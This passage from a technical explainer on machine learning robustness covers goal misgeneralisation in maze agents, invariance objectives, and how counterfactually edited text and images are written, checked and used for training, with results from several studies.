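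In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data were consistent with a goal defined by either colour or shape, so the learning algorithm's bias towards colour determined which one the agent pursued.

An agent can succeed in a test without having learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A test of what an agent has learned therefore needs a baseline that ignores the intended goal.

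### Reasoning problems in several subjects

Developers can create training environments for language models by rewriting the same problem to be about different subjects. The logic stays the same while the subject varies, much as the colours of the digits vary in Colored MNIST. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used GPT-4.5 to extract the logical structure of 50,000 reasoning problems and write versions of each about mathematics, medicine, law and science. They then trained a much smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on worked solutions to these versions.

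Their method compares the gradients from the four versions, meaning the change in each parameter that would reduce the error on each version. If $\bar g_d$ is the average gradient for parameter $d$ and $V_d$ is its variance across the versions, the update uses

$$g_d=\bar g_d\,e^{-\tau V_d},\qquad \tau=0.5.$$

Suppose the four gradients for one parameter are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and those for another are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Both average 1, but their variances are 0 and 4. The first update remains 1, and the second shrinks to 0.14. Parameters whose updates would help with some subjects and hurt with others therefore change little.

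The table shows accuracy on out-of-distribution problems from ARB, a benchmark of advanced reasoning.

| Training | OOD accuracy on ARB |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% |
| Problems from a single subject | 65.8% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Four subjects, gradients simply averaged | 75.1% |
| Four subjects, full method | 79.4% |

Averaging the gradients over the four subjects gave 10.0 of the 14.3 points gained over ERM, and the special update added the other 4.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data, though having more text for each problem may account for part of it. The objective also made a clear difference, unlike in DomainBed, and Cheng and colleagues found that it added 3.7 to 4.4 points on three benchmarks. It may have helped here because these environments fit the method's assumption unusually well, since each group contains the same logical problem in four forms.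 Grouping unrelated problems instead lowered the full method's accuracy to 73.6%, below that of simple averaging with matched versions.

Rewriting also creates a new way for test data to leak into training. If one version of a problem is in the training set and another in the test set, the model may recognise a structure it has already seen solved. Cheng and colleagues normally kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. When they split the versions at random, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2%. This false gain of 9.8 points is more than twice the real gain from their special update.

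## How to write counterfactual examples and train on them

Cheng and colleagues trained on label-preserving edits of reasoning problems. Developers can make similar edits for any task where they can specify what should determine the label. They do not need data from several environments, because each edited copy differs from its original in a known way.

### From one review to a training pair

1. Name the property that should decide the label and, if possible, a feature that should not.
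2. Copy a training example and change one of these, leaving everything else as it is.
3. Give the copy the label that now applies.
4. Check the copy for a wrong label and for unintended changes.
5. Add the copy to the training data and record which original it belongs to.

The table shows both kinds of edit for an invented film review. The reviewer's opinion should decide the label, and the genre should not.

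| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Adam Sandler is dull in this comedy, and the ending is predictable. 3 stars out of 10. | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | Adam Sandler is brilliant in this comedy, and the ending is a surprise. 8 stars out of 10. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | Hugh Grant is dull in this romance, and the ending is predictable. 3 stars out of 10. | Negative |

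*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses the change of actor to show that genre can influence a predicted rating. The label-flipping edit has to change what the review says about the acting and the ending as well as the star rating, because changing only the rating would leave "dull" and "predictable" under a positive label.

Developers may not know which features to suspect. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model small batches of training texts without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. The model returns each pattern with a short expression that is true or false for any text. Developers can then count how often each pattern agrees with the label before paying for edits.

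### What the edits do to a spurious feature

Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label in 85 of 100 examples. Applying a label-flipping edit to each example, while leaving the feature unchanged, produces 100 copies in which the two agree only 15 times. Across all 200 examples they agree 100 times, or 50%, so the feature no longer predicts the label. Label-preserving edits that reverse the feature give the same result.

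In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, simple classifiers trained on the original film reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. The people who revised the reviews to reverse their sentiment had no reason to change these words, so each word appeared about equally often under both labels in the combined data.

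Now suppose that a fifth of the label-flipping edits, spread evenly, also reverse the feature. Of these 20 edits, 17 come from originals in which feature and label agreed, and they agree again after both change. Of the other 80 edits, 12 come from originals in which they disagreed, and these now agree. The total is 85 + 17 + 12 = 114 out of 200, or 57%, so the shortcut survives in a weaker form. In general, if the feature agrees with the label at rate $p$ and a share $q$ of the edits also reverse it, the combined rate is

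$$\tfrac12+q\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Wrong labels instead lower the correct rule's accuracy on the training data. If 40 of the 100 edits fail to change the reviewer's opinion but are given the new label anyway, the spurious feature still matches 50% of the labels. But a rule that was right on every original now matches only 160 of the 200 labels, or 80%.

Incomplete edits can also make a model ignore true features that the editors left unchanged. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this myopia. To measure it, they compare two linear classifiers with an ideal one that uses all the true features and no spurious ones. Let $\Phi_e$ be the ideal weights on the edited true features, $\Phi_u$ those on the unedited true features, and $\Phi_r$ the weights that training on the originals gives to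 the spurious features. The cosine similarity to the ideal classifier is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{|\Phi_r|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2+|\Phi_u|^2}}}\ \text{ without edits},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2}}}\ \text{ with edits}.$$

If all three weights have size 1, the similarity is 0.82 without edits and 0.71 with them, so adding incomplete edits makes the classifier worse. If the unedited features have half that weight, the edits raise the similarity from 0.75 to 0.89. The formula assumes normally distributed features, but it suggests why counterfactual data may help more in sentiment analysis, where an editor can change most of the relevant words, than in tasks with many ways to flip the label.

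Another problem is that the model may be able to recognise edited text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original from revised reviews, and it was right 77.3% of the time. In the example with 200 texts, a model that recognised every edit could follow the feature on the originals and do the opposite on the edited copies, and it would be right 85% of the time. A model that detected edits as accurately as BERT would still be right 69% of the time, if its detection errors were unrelated to the feature. Developers can test their own edits by training a classifier to distinguish them from the originals.

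### People, retrieval and language models as editors

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They left out the longest fifth of the reviews and showed each sampled review to two editors. They asked the editors to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%. Each revision took around five minutes and cost $0.65.

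Editors reversed opinions in many ways, such as changing ratings or adjectives, adding sarcastic quotation marks, or turning a claim that something was fantastic into a claim that it was supposed to be fantastic. When two editors revised the same review, their changes overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. One revision per review therefore covers only some of the wording that could decide its label.

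In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) combine retrieval with a language model to obtain more varied edits. They train a search system on reviews that people have revised. It learns to place a review close to its revised version and far from a paraphrase with the same meaning, so it retrieves text on a similar subject with the opposite label. Given a complaint about an opaque and boring sequel, it searches about 8 million sentences from film and business reviews and finds ones such as "The most delightful trailer ever".

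The retrieved sentence may be about something else, so CORE keeps only its main words. It then prompts GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the review, these words, four worked examples, and instructions based on those for the human editors. GPT-3 revises the review using some of the words. When one review called an actor's appearance "lamentable", GPT-3 alone changed this to "wonderful", while CORE used "spectacular", which came from a retrieved sentence.

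CORE's edits were varied, but when Dixit and colleagues read 100 of its edited film reviews, 41% had the wrong label. The edits were also much larger than those made by people, with an edit distance from the original of 0.51 compared with 0.16, where 0 means no change. The researchers also report self-BLEU as evidence of diversity, but they calculate it between each edit and its own original, so it mostly shows again that the edits are larger. Better evidence of diversity is that CORE used negation 691 times in sentence pairs for natural language inference, while GPT-3 alone used it 1,400 times.

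In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately allow larger edits, arguing that minimal edits produce simplistic changes and lack the variety of natural text. But each extra change may also alter a spurious feature, and more changes make it harder to tell which one the new label depends on.

A language model can also write edits without retrieval. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found this promising for most tasks but difficult for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two named things in a text are connected. Newer systems let the model try again. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, prompt a language model for an edit, test whether a classifier now predicts the target label, and return failed edits with feedback, stopping as soon as an edit succeeds. The table compares iFlip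 with a single direct request, using LLaMA3.3-70B as the editor and BERT as the classifier.

| Text to edit | Prediction changed after one request | Prediction changed after the loop with written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News articles | 41.6% | 90.0% |
| First sentence of an inference pair | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| Second sentence of an inference pair | 53.4% | 68.0% |

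Most of the improvement seems to come from repeated attempts. With a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B, one direct request changed the prediction for 58.5% of film reviews, the loop without feedback for 96.4%, and the loop with written feedback for 98.4%. Stopping early matters too, because further revisions can undo a successful edit.

Developers can sometimes use existing annotations to edit images in ways that change the correct label. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) used photographs from which an image generator had erased annotated objects, and removed those objects from the labels. For questions about images, they masked the regions that people had looked at to find the answer.

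Human editors are the safest choice for a small dataset or a test set. For thousands of examples, it is more practical to use a language model and have people check a sample of its edits. Retrieval is worth adding if the model keeps making the same few changes. It can also help human editors, who made more varied edits when Dixit and colleagues showed them retrieved sentences.

### Checking the edits

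An edit can change the correct label without changing a classifier's prediction, so using a classifier to check edits can strengthen a spurious correlation. Suppose that all 100 label-flipping edits in the earlier example are perfect, but the classifier that checks them relies entirely on the spurious feature. It accepts only the 15 copies in which the feature agrees with the new label. Feature and label then agree in 100 of the remaining 115 examples, or 87%, up from 85% before the edits. If the editor revises the other 85 copies until they pass, it has to reverse the feature in each, and agreement rises to 185 out of 200, or 92.5%.

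Real classifiers usually depend only partly on a spurious feature, so the effect will be smaller. But any system that uses a model's prediction to decide which edits to keep has this risk, including the loop in *iFlip*. *Macro* (2026) uses a similar filter, adding an edited text to the training data only if a language model assigns it the target label. The model that checks the edits should therefore not be a classifier trained on the data the edits are meant to correct.

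*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as checkers by comparing their labels with those of 90 native English speakers. The speakers read edits by five language models and chose the label that fitted each text. Models that came from a different family than the editor and were not fine-tuned on the dataset agreed with people most often. Fine-tuned classifiers generally had the highest accuracy on the original task but were often among the worst checkers.

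Even the best checker differed from the human results by 22.78 percentage points on average. People judged that 42% to 73% of the edited film reviews had a new label, while the checkers usually reported a higher share. For inference pairs, people judged that every edit had changed the label, but the checkers missed 14% to 62% of these changes. The study used open models available by early 2025, so current editors and checkers probably do better, but developers still need people to label a sample without seeing the target label.

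A rewritten text can fit its new label and still differ from the original in unintended ways. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when asked to change only a text's sentiment. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites each text twice, first to the opposite sentiment and then back, and compares the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

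The method requires the side effects to be the same on average in both directions. Reber and colleagues use it to measure what influences a model, but the two rewrites could also serve as a training pair. Since both texts are rewrites, a model could not use spelling to tell originals from edits.

Edits do not have to be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026), which rewrites texts to find which irrelevant properties affect a model's judgement, shows mathematically that errors are tolerable if they are small relative to the intended change. Some failed edits are useful. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a generator edits an image to turn it into one of another class, and a person or program checks whether the edit changed the feature that determines the label. If it did not, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label.

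### Three ways to train on pairs

The simplest method is to add the edited copies to the original training data and train as usual. This needs no change to the model and works for both kinds of edit. However, it doesn't use the information about which copy belongs to which original, and a network may still learn a shortcut if the edits cover only some of the examples.

**As a penalty on differences.** With a label-preserving pair $x$ and $\tilde x$, developers can penalize the model for treating the two differently. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Domain Generalization via Logit Attribution Matching*, compare several such penalties. Let $f(x)$ be the network's internal features and $W_y$ the weights with which the final layer turns them into a score for the correct class $y$. Their own penalty is

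$$\big\|W_y\odot\big(f(x)-f(\tilde x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The penalty therefore compares how much each feature contributes to the score for the correct class.

Suppose the features are (3, 2) for the original and (4, 0) for the copy, and the weights are (1, 0.5). Both scores are 4, so a penalty on the difference between scores is zero even though the network responds differently to the two inputs. The contributions are (3, 1) and (4, 0), so a penalty on the difference between contributions is 2.

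Matching the features directly would give a penalty of 5. Part of that penalty would remain even if the correct class gave the second feature no weight, so it could distort a feature that another class needs. Gao and colleagues' version avoids both problems. None of these penalties suits a label-flipping pair, because its outputs should differ.

**As gradient supervision.** Label-flipping pairs show which change to the input should change the answer, and Teney and colleagues train the model to respond to that change. Let $x_i$ be a negative review and $x_j$ its positive copy, both represented as lists of numbers by a text encoder. The input gradient $g_i=\nabla_x f(x_i)$ gives the direction in which the model's score for "positive" rises fastest. The extra loss is

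$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}=1-\frac{g_i\cdot(x_j-x_i)}{\|g_i\|\,\|x_j-x_i\|}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}$ is 0 when the gradient points along the edit and 1 when it is perpendicular to the edit. Training minimizes the usual loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}$.

For example, let two numbers describe a review, the first for opinion and the second for genre. The original is (−1, 1) and the edited copy is (1, 1), so the edit is the vector (2, 0). A linear model that uses only opinion has the gradient (1, 0) and no extra loss. A model that uses both equally has the gradient (1, 1) and an extra loss of 0.29, and a model that uses only genre has an extra loss of 1.

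Any side effect of the edit becomes part of the target. If the copy were (1, 0) because the editor also changed the genre, the edit would point along (2, −1), and the loss would be lowest for a model that gives genre half as much weight as opinion.

The gradient describes the model only near $x_i$, so the method works best for small edits. It also needs two extra backward passes per batch. The pairing matters, since sentiment classifiers trained with randomly matched pairs did no better than chance on film reviews.

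### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch and colleagues give a formal definition of counterfactual invariance. Let $Z$ be a property that should not affect the output, such as genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been with $Z=z$ and everything else unchanged. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

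Training on edited pairs enforces this invariance directly, but the pairs may be hard to produce. Veitch and colleagues instead look for a consequence of the invariance that developers can measure in ordinary data that records $Z$. This consequence depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

A reviewer's opinion of a film comes before the review, so the label causes the text. Suppose 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive, compared with 40% for horror films, and both genres are equally common. A perfect classifier then predicts "positive" twice as often for romantic comedies, even if it ignores genre. If a penalty forced it to predict "positive" equally often for both, at least 20% of its predictions would be wrong. The right penalty compares the classifier's outputs between genres separately for positive and negative reviews.

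The direction is reversed when a model predicts how many readers will call a product review helpful, because readers vote after reading the text. Here $Z$ is the review's sentiment. Suppose books receive more positive reviews than other products and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily. Sentiment is then correlated with the votes, but a model that ignores sentiment should give similar outputs for positive and negative reviews overall.

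Comparing only the reviews with many votes would be a mistake. A positive review may have got its votes because it was about a book, while a negative one more often got them because it was well written. The negative reviews in this group are therefore better written on average, and the penalty would count against a model that detected this difference.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on product reviews in which they had altered common words to carry a spurious signal. In these data, the label caused the text. With the right penalty, changing the signal altered 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the wrong penalty. On a more natural version of the test, the wrong penalty made models more sensitive to the irrelevant change. Even the right penalty cannot guarantee invariance, because it compares groups of reviews rather than two versions of the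 same review.

How invariance affects OOD accuracy also depends on the causal direction. Veitch and colleagues consider new data in which the causal relations and the overall share of each label stay the same, but the spurious link between $Z$ and the label changes. If the label causes the text, the best invariant model on the training data is also the best invariant model on the new data.

If the text causes the label, this result needs further assumptions. The part of the text that $Z$ does not affect must contain everything useful for predicting the label once $Z$ is known. If the spurious link comes from a shared cause, such as the type of product, that cause must also add to the label without changing the text's effect on the label. Otherwise, good writing might earn many votes for books but few for shoes, and no model could learn the new relation between text and votes from the old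 data.

A model that is not invariant can still predict better than one that is. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful in every environment. A model that is invariant to sentiment can't use that extra length and detail. The developer therefore has to decide whether all of a property's effects are irrelevant, or only its accidental link to the label.

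In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) treat label-preserving edits as partial interventions on the input. These edits can reduce the bias from a hidden shared cause if they alter the spurious features. Rotating photographs of birds, for example, does little to break a link between birds and forests.

### When the editor guesses the context

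A counterfactual edit can be correct but incomplete. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider predicting how helpful a review is, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. They assume that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and that half of each group like the product.

| Reviewer | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
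|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive | Negative |
| Sarcastic | Neutral | Positive |

An editor who sees a positive review will assume that its writer is straightforward and liked the product, which is right 90% of the time. To reverse the opinion, the editor writes a negative version and keeps the helpfulness label. But a sarcastic person who disliked the product could also have written the positive review, and would have written a neutral one if they had liked the product. The editor never writes this neutral version, so training on the pair doesn't require the model to treat neutral reviews the same way.

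Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context before editing an example never imposes a stronger invariance than considering all contexts, because every version an editor can produce after guessing is also possible when all contexts count. They then construct a case in which the guess imposes a weaker invariance: full invariance requires the same output for every input, but the guessed edits allow two different outputs.

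The theorem shows that such edits do not guarantee invariance, not that every model trained on them will fail. In the sarcastic-reviewer example, the problem disappears if the training data also contain neutral reviews. Only sarcastic people who like the product write these, so an editor would reverse the opinion by making the tone positive. This produces the pair that the training data lacked. The problem is therefore most serious for kinds of text that are rare or absent in the training data.

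Mouli and colleagues recommend covering all likely contexts instead of only the most likely one. Developers can suggest contexts to human editors, such as "the reviewer is being sarcastic", and ask for one version of each text per context. They can also put the same instruction in a language model's prompt.

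## How counterfactual training data performs outside its own dataset

Label-flipping edits stop a spurious feature from predicting the label in the training data, but the model may still do no better on unedited data. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2020, partly because they compared edited data against different baselines. Adding an edited copy of every example doubles the training set, and a larger training set usually helps whatever it contains. A fair test therefore compares edited data with the same amount of unedited data.

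Text experiments before 2025 used models such as BERT, which are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are now of historical interest. The experiments' designs still matter because most later studies lack an equal-sized comparison.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* tested classifiers on film reviews and on copies that people had edited to reverse the opinion. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here uses only word counts.

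| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised copies | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

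The SVM trained on 1,700 originals did no better than chance on revised reviews. Training on 19,000 originals helped only a little, while adding the revised copies raised its accuracy to 87.3%. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because pretraining had exposed it to far more text. On original reviews, the two classifiers were 1.4 and 1.7 points less accurate when trained on the mixed set than when trained on the same number of originals.

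The effect was larger for natural language inference, where editors revised one sentence of each pair. After training on 8,300 original pairs, BERT scored 44.6% on pairs with a revised first sentence. Training on a mix of original and revised pairs, also 8,300 in total, raised this to 64.6%, while training on 500,000 original pairs raised it only to 54.3%. In the original data, many labels can be guessed from the second sentence alone, and a network that saw only that sentence scored 69.0%. Revising the first sentence changes the label but not the second sentence, so the network's predictions stayed the same and it scored 15.4% on the revised pairs.

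These tests favour edited training data because the same editors wrote the training and test revisions, following the same instructions. The researchers therefore also tested the review classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Classifiers trained on originals and revisions beat those trained on an equal number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons, but these test sets did not have equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

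In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the tests with balanced labels. They also tried four automatic style-transfer programs, which rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on equal amounts of data.

| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
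| Originals only | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Originals and human edits | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| Originals and automatic edits, best program | 78.4% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Originals and automatic edits, worst program | 61.8% | 62.7% | 77.1% |

Human edits improved all four types of classifier on all three sources, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. The researchers write that automatic edits often beat originals alone, but this happened in only 8 of their 48 comparisons. The programs that made the automatic edits date from 2017 to 2020, so this result is weak evidence about edits by current language models.

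They also tested whether the edited words carry the information that transfers to new sources. The idea comes from a small linear model in which a hidden factor $z$ influences a true feature $x_1=z+u_1$ and a spurious one $x_2=z+u_2$. The label is $y=x_1+u_y$, and $z$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. Linear regression gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0. If noise of variance 1 is added to $x_1$, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, so the model relies partly on the spurious feature. Adding noise to the edited words should therefore hurt performance most on new sources, while adding it to the other words should do less harm there or even help.

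The SVM behaved as predicted. Replacing the edited words in its training reviews with random words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points with the first change and 13.6 points with the second, so the unedited words also helped it. This pattern did not appear when the words were chosen by a network's attention weights instead of human edits.

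### Edited data against more ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested how well models trained on the edited inference pairs perform on other datasets. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three kinds of training set: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source (SNLI), and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew five samples of ordinary pairs and made 20 training runs for each training set. The main test was MNLI, which takes its sentences from ten varied sources, whereas the first sentence of each SNLI pair describes a scene.

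Median accuracy on MNLI was no higher with edited pairs than with the same number of ordinary ones. Both sets gave higher accuracy than the 1,700 original pairs, so the edits helped only as more data usually does. One likely reason they did no better than ordinary pairs is that an edited copy repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

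On most of the challenge sets, which target particular weaknesses, training on the edited and ordinary data again gave similar results. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves the correct label unchanged. There, adding the edits to the 1,700 original examples lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, paying for edits as training data has no obvious value.

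This is consistent with the 20-point gain on pairs with a revised first sentence. BERT learned from the edits to handle the kind of change the editors had made, but MNLI differs in many other ways.

### Why narrow edits can do harm

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Joshi and He, offers an explanation for these results. Suppose the first sentence says that two children are eating pizza, and the second says that two children are eating. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence to create a contradiction. A model trained on this pair learns to compare the verbs but not the numbers, so it may miss the contradiction when the second sentence says that three children are eating. A model trained on an ordinary dataset could have learned to compare the numbers too.

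In their linear model, a spurious feature is as informative during training as all the true features together. They measure error as the average squared distance from an ideal model's output, on data where the spurious feature is random. Without edits, the error is 0.17, and complete edits reduce it to zero. If the edits change only features that carry a quarter of the true signal, the error rises to 0.30, because the model ignores the other three quarters along with the spurious feature.

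Joshi and He tested this by sorting the human edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each edited training set had 700 original pairs and their 700 edited copies, and the comparison set had 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column shows accuracy on a test set built from one type of edit, averaged over five seeds.

| Type of edit in training | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
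|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions gave the second-highest score in the table on insertions, but on changed negations it scored 14 points lower than training without edits. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, lowered scores on other types the least.

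Narrow edits did not always hurt performance. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on data that included examples with replaced words beat training on the same amount of unedited data on all five types of test, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Only 7% of the training examples were edited, so the model still had many ordinary examples to learn the other features from. This may explain why the edits did not hurt here.

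In further experiments, Joshi and He found three conditions that affect whether edited inference pairs help on MNLI:

- **Variety.** With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose as they included more types of edit. With all types included, it was higher than with unedited data.
- **Amount of data.** The edited data did better below about 2,000 examples. With more, ordinary data overtook it, which fits Huang and colleagues' result with 8,300 pairs.
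- **Pretraining.** BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% without.

The successful tests on review sites used BERT or weaker models and only 3,400 reviews, and both conditions favour edits. Sentiment analysis also suits edits, as Fan and colleagues' theory suggests.

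Another cause of the harm on the negation test is that editors often contradict a sentence by adding "not". This made contradictions even more common among the pairs containing a negation, which strengthened the existing shortcut of predicting contradiction from a negation. Models trained on the edited data scored 49.6% on the test with the added phrase, compared with 57.5% for models trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. On natural MNLI pairs where a negation does not indicate a contradiction, the scores were 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data.

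### More varied automatic edits

CORE, which retrieves text with the opposite label before asking GPT-3 for an edit, was built to address this lack of variety. Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 of its edits to the full set of IMDb film reviews, an increase of 7%, and trained DeBERTa, a stronger model than RoBERTa. They tested it on tweets, short sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and Yelp reviews.

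| Added to the film reviews | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 1,700 human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,700 GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| 1,700 CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% |

CORE's edits beat the human edits on all three tests, even though 41% of a sample of CORE's edits had the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of CORE's edits. The comparison with ordinary data is less convincing. Adding a small number of genuine Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points, a drop so large that something about those reviews probably made them unsuitable. Extra IMDb reviews would have been a better control. CORE also searched a collection that included Yelp reviews, so its edits may have exposed the model to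 wording from one of the test sources.

For inference, the researchers added 9,500 edits to MNLI and compared them with about as many pairs from WaNLI, a separate dataset built with human checking. The largest differences appeared on HANS, a test in which two sentences share most of their words but the first often does not imply the second. Accuracy was 68.2% with no additions, 70.9% with WaNLI and 72.6% with CORE. It fell to 64.4% with GPT-3's edits made without retrieval and to 60.5% with edits based on a simple keyword search. These results support Joshi and He's warning about repetitive edits, since GPT-3 without retrieval used negation twice as often as CORE.

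However, CORE beat WaNLI on only three of the ten test sets, and most of the differences were small. CORE's varied edits avoided the harm that narrower edits caused, but were not clearly better than a similar amount of good new data.

### Edits in seven languages

By 2026, language models could write edits without a separate search system, but the quality of the edits still affected the result. *Macro*, from May 2026, compared three ways of producing them with Gemma3-12B, an open language model. The simplest prompts the model to find the most important words and replace them. The second trains the model on its best edits. The third, Macro, trains the model on pairs of better and worse edits, and rewards edits that change the predicted label with few alterations.

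The researchers then trained the same model to classify short texts by topic in seven languages, including English and Swahili. One of the two datasets covers general subjects such as sport and politics, and the other consists of Bible verses.

| Training data | General topics | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 92.5% | 76.9% |
| With edits from the simple prompt | 91.8% | 75.2% |
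| With edits from the model trained on its best edits | 93.0% | 76.6% |
| With edits from Macro | 93.1% | 77.2% |

The gains are too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that augmentation helps only when the edits are good enough. Scores on Bible verses change in steps of 0.9 points, which implies about 111 test verses per language. Macro's average lead on these verses amounts to about three more correct answers out of 777. The loss from the simple prompt is larger, at about 13 answers. Macro improved accuracy in seven of the 14 combinations of language and dataset, lowered it in six and left one unchanged.

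The study also does not settle the dispute about OOD accuracy, because its test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts and it did not compare the edits with an equal amount of additional ordinary text.

### Edited images

Image edits can help a model that depends too much on one part of an object. A classifier may recognise a swan mainly by its head, for example, and fail when the head is hidden even though the neck and wings are visible. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, look for such regions and weaken them:

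1. Divide a training photograph into regions and pick a class that the model might confuse with the correct one.
2. Add regions to a set one at a time, each time choosing the region whose removal most favours the wrong class.
3. Replace the chosen regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured content.
4. Keep the edited photograph only if the model is less sure of the correct class but still chooses it.
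5. Train on the original and the edited copy, both with the original label.

They trained three networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions, and on a set of sketches.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary | 71.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | With edits | 77.1% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
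| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 79.0% | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | With edits | 81.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 79.0% | 36.8% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-101 | With edits | 78.9% | 38.4% | 26.8% |

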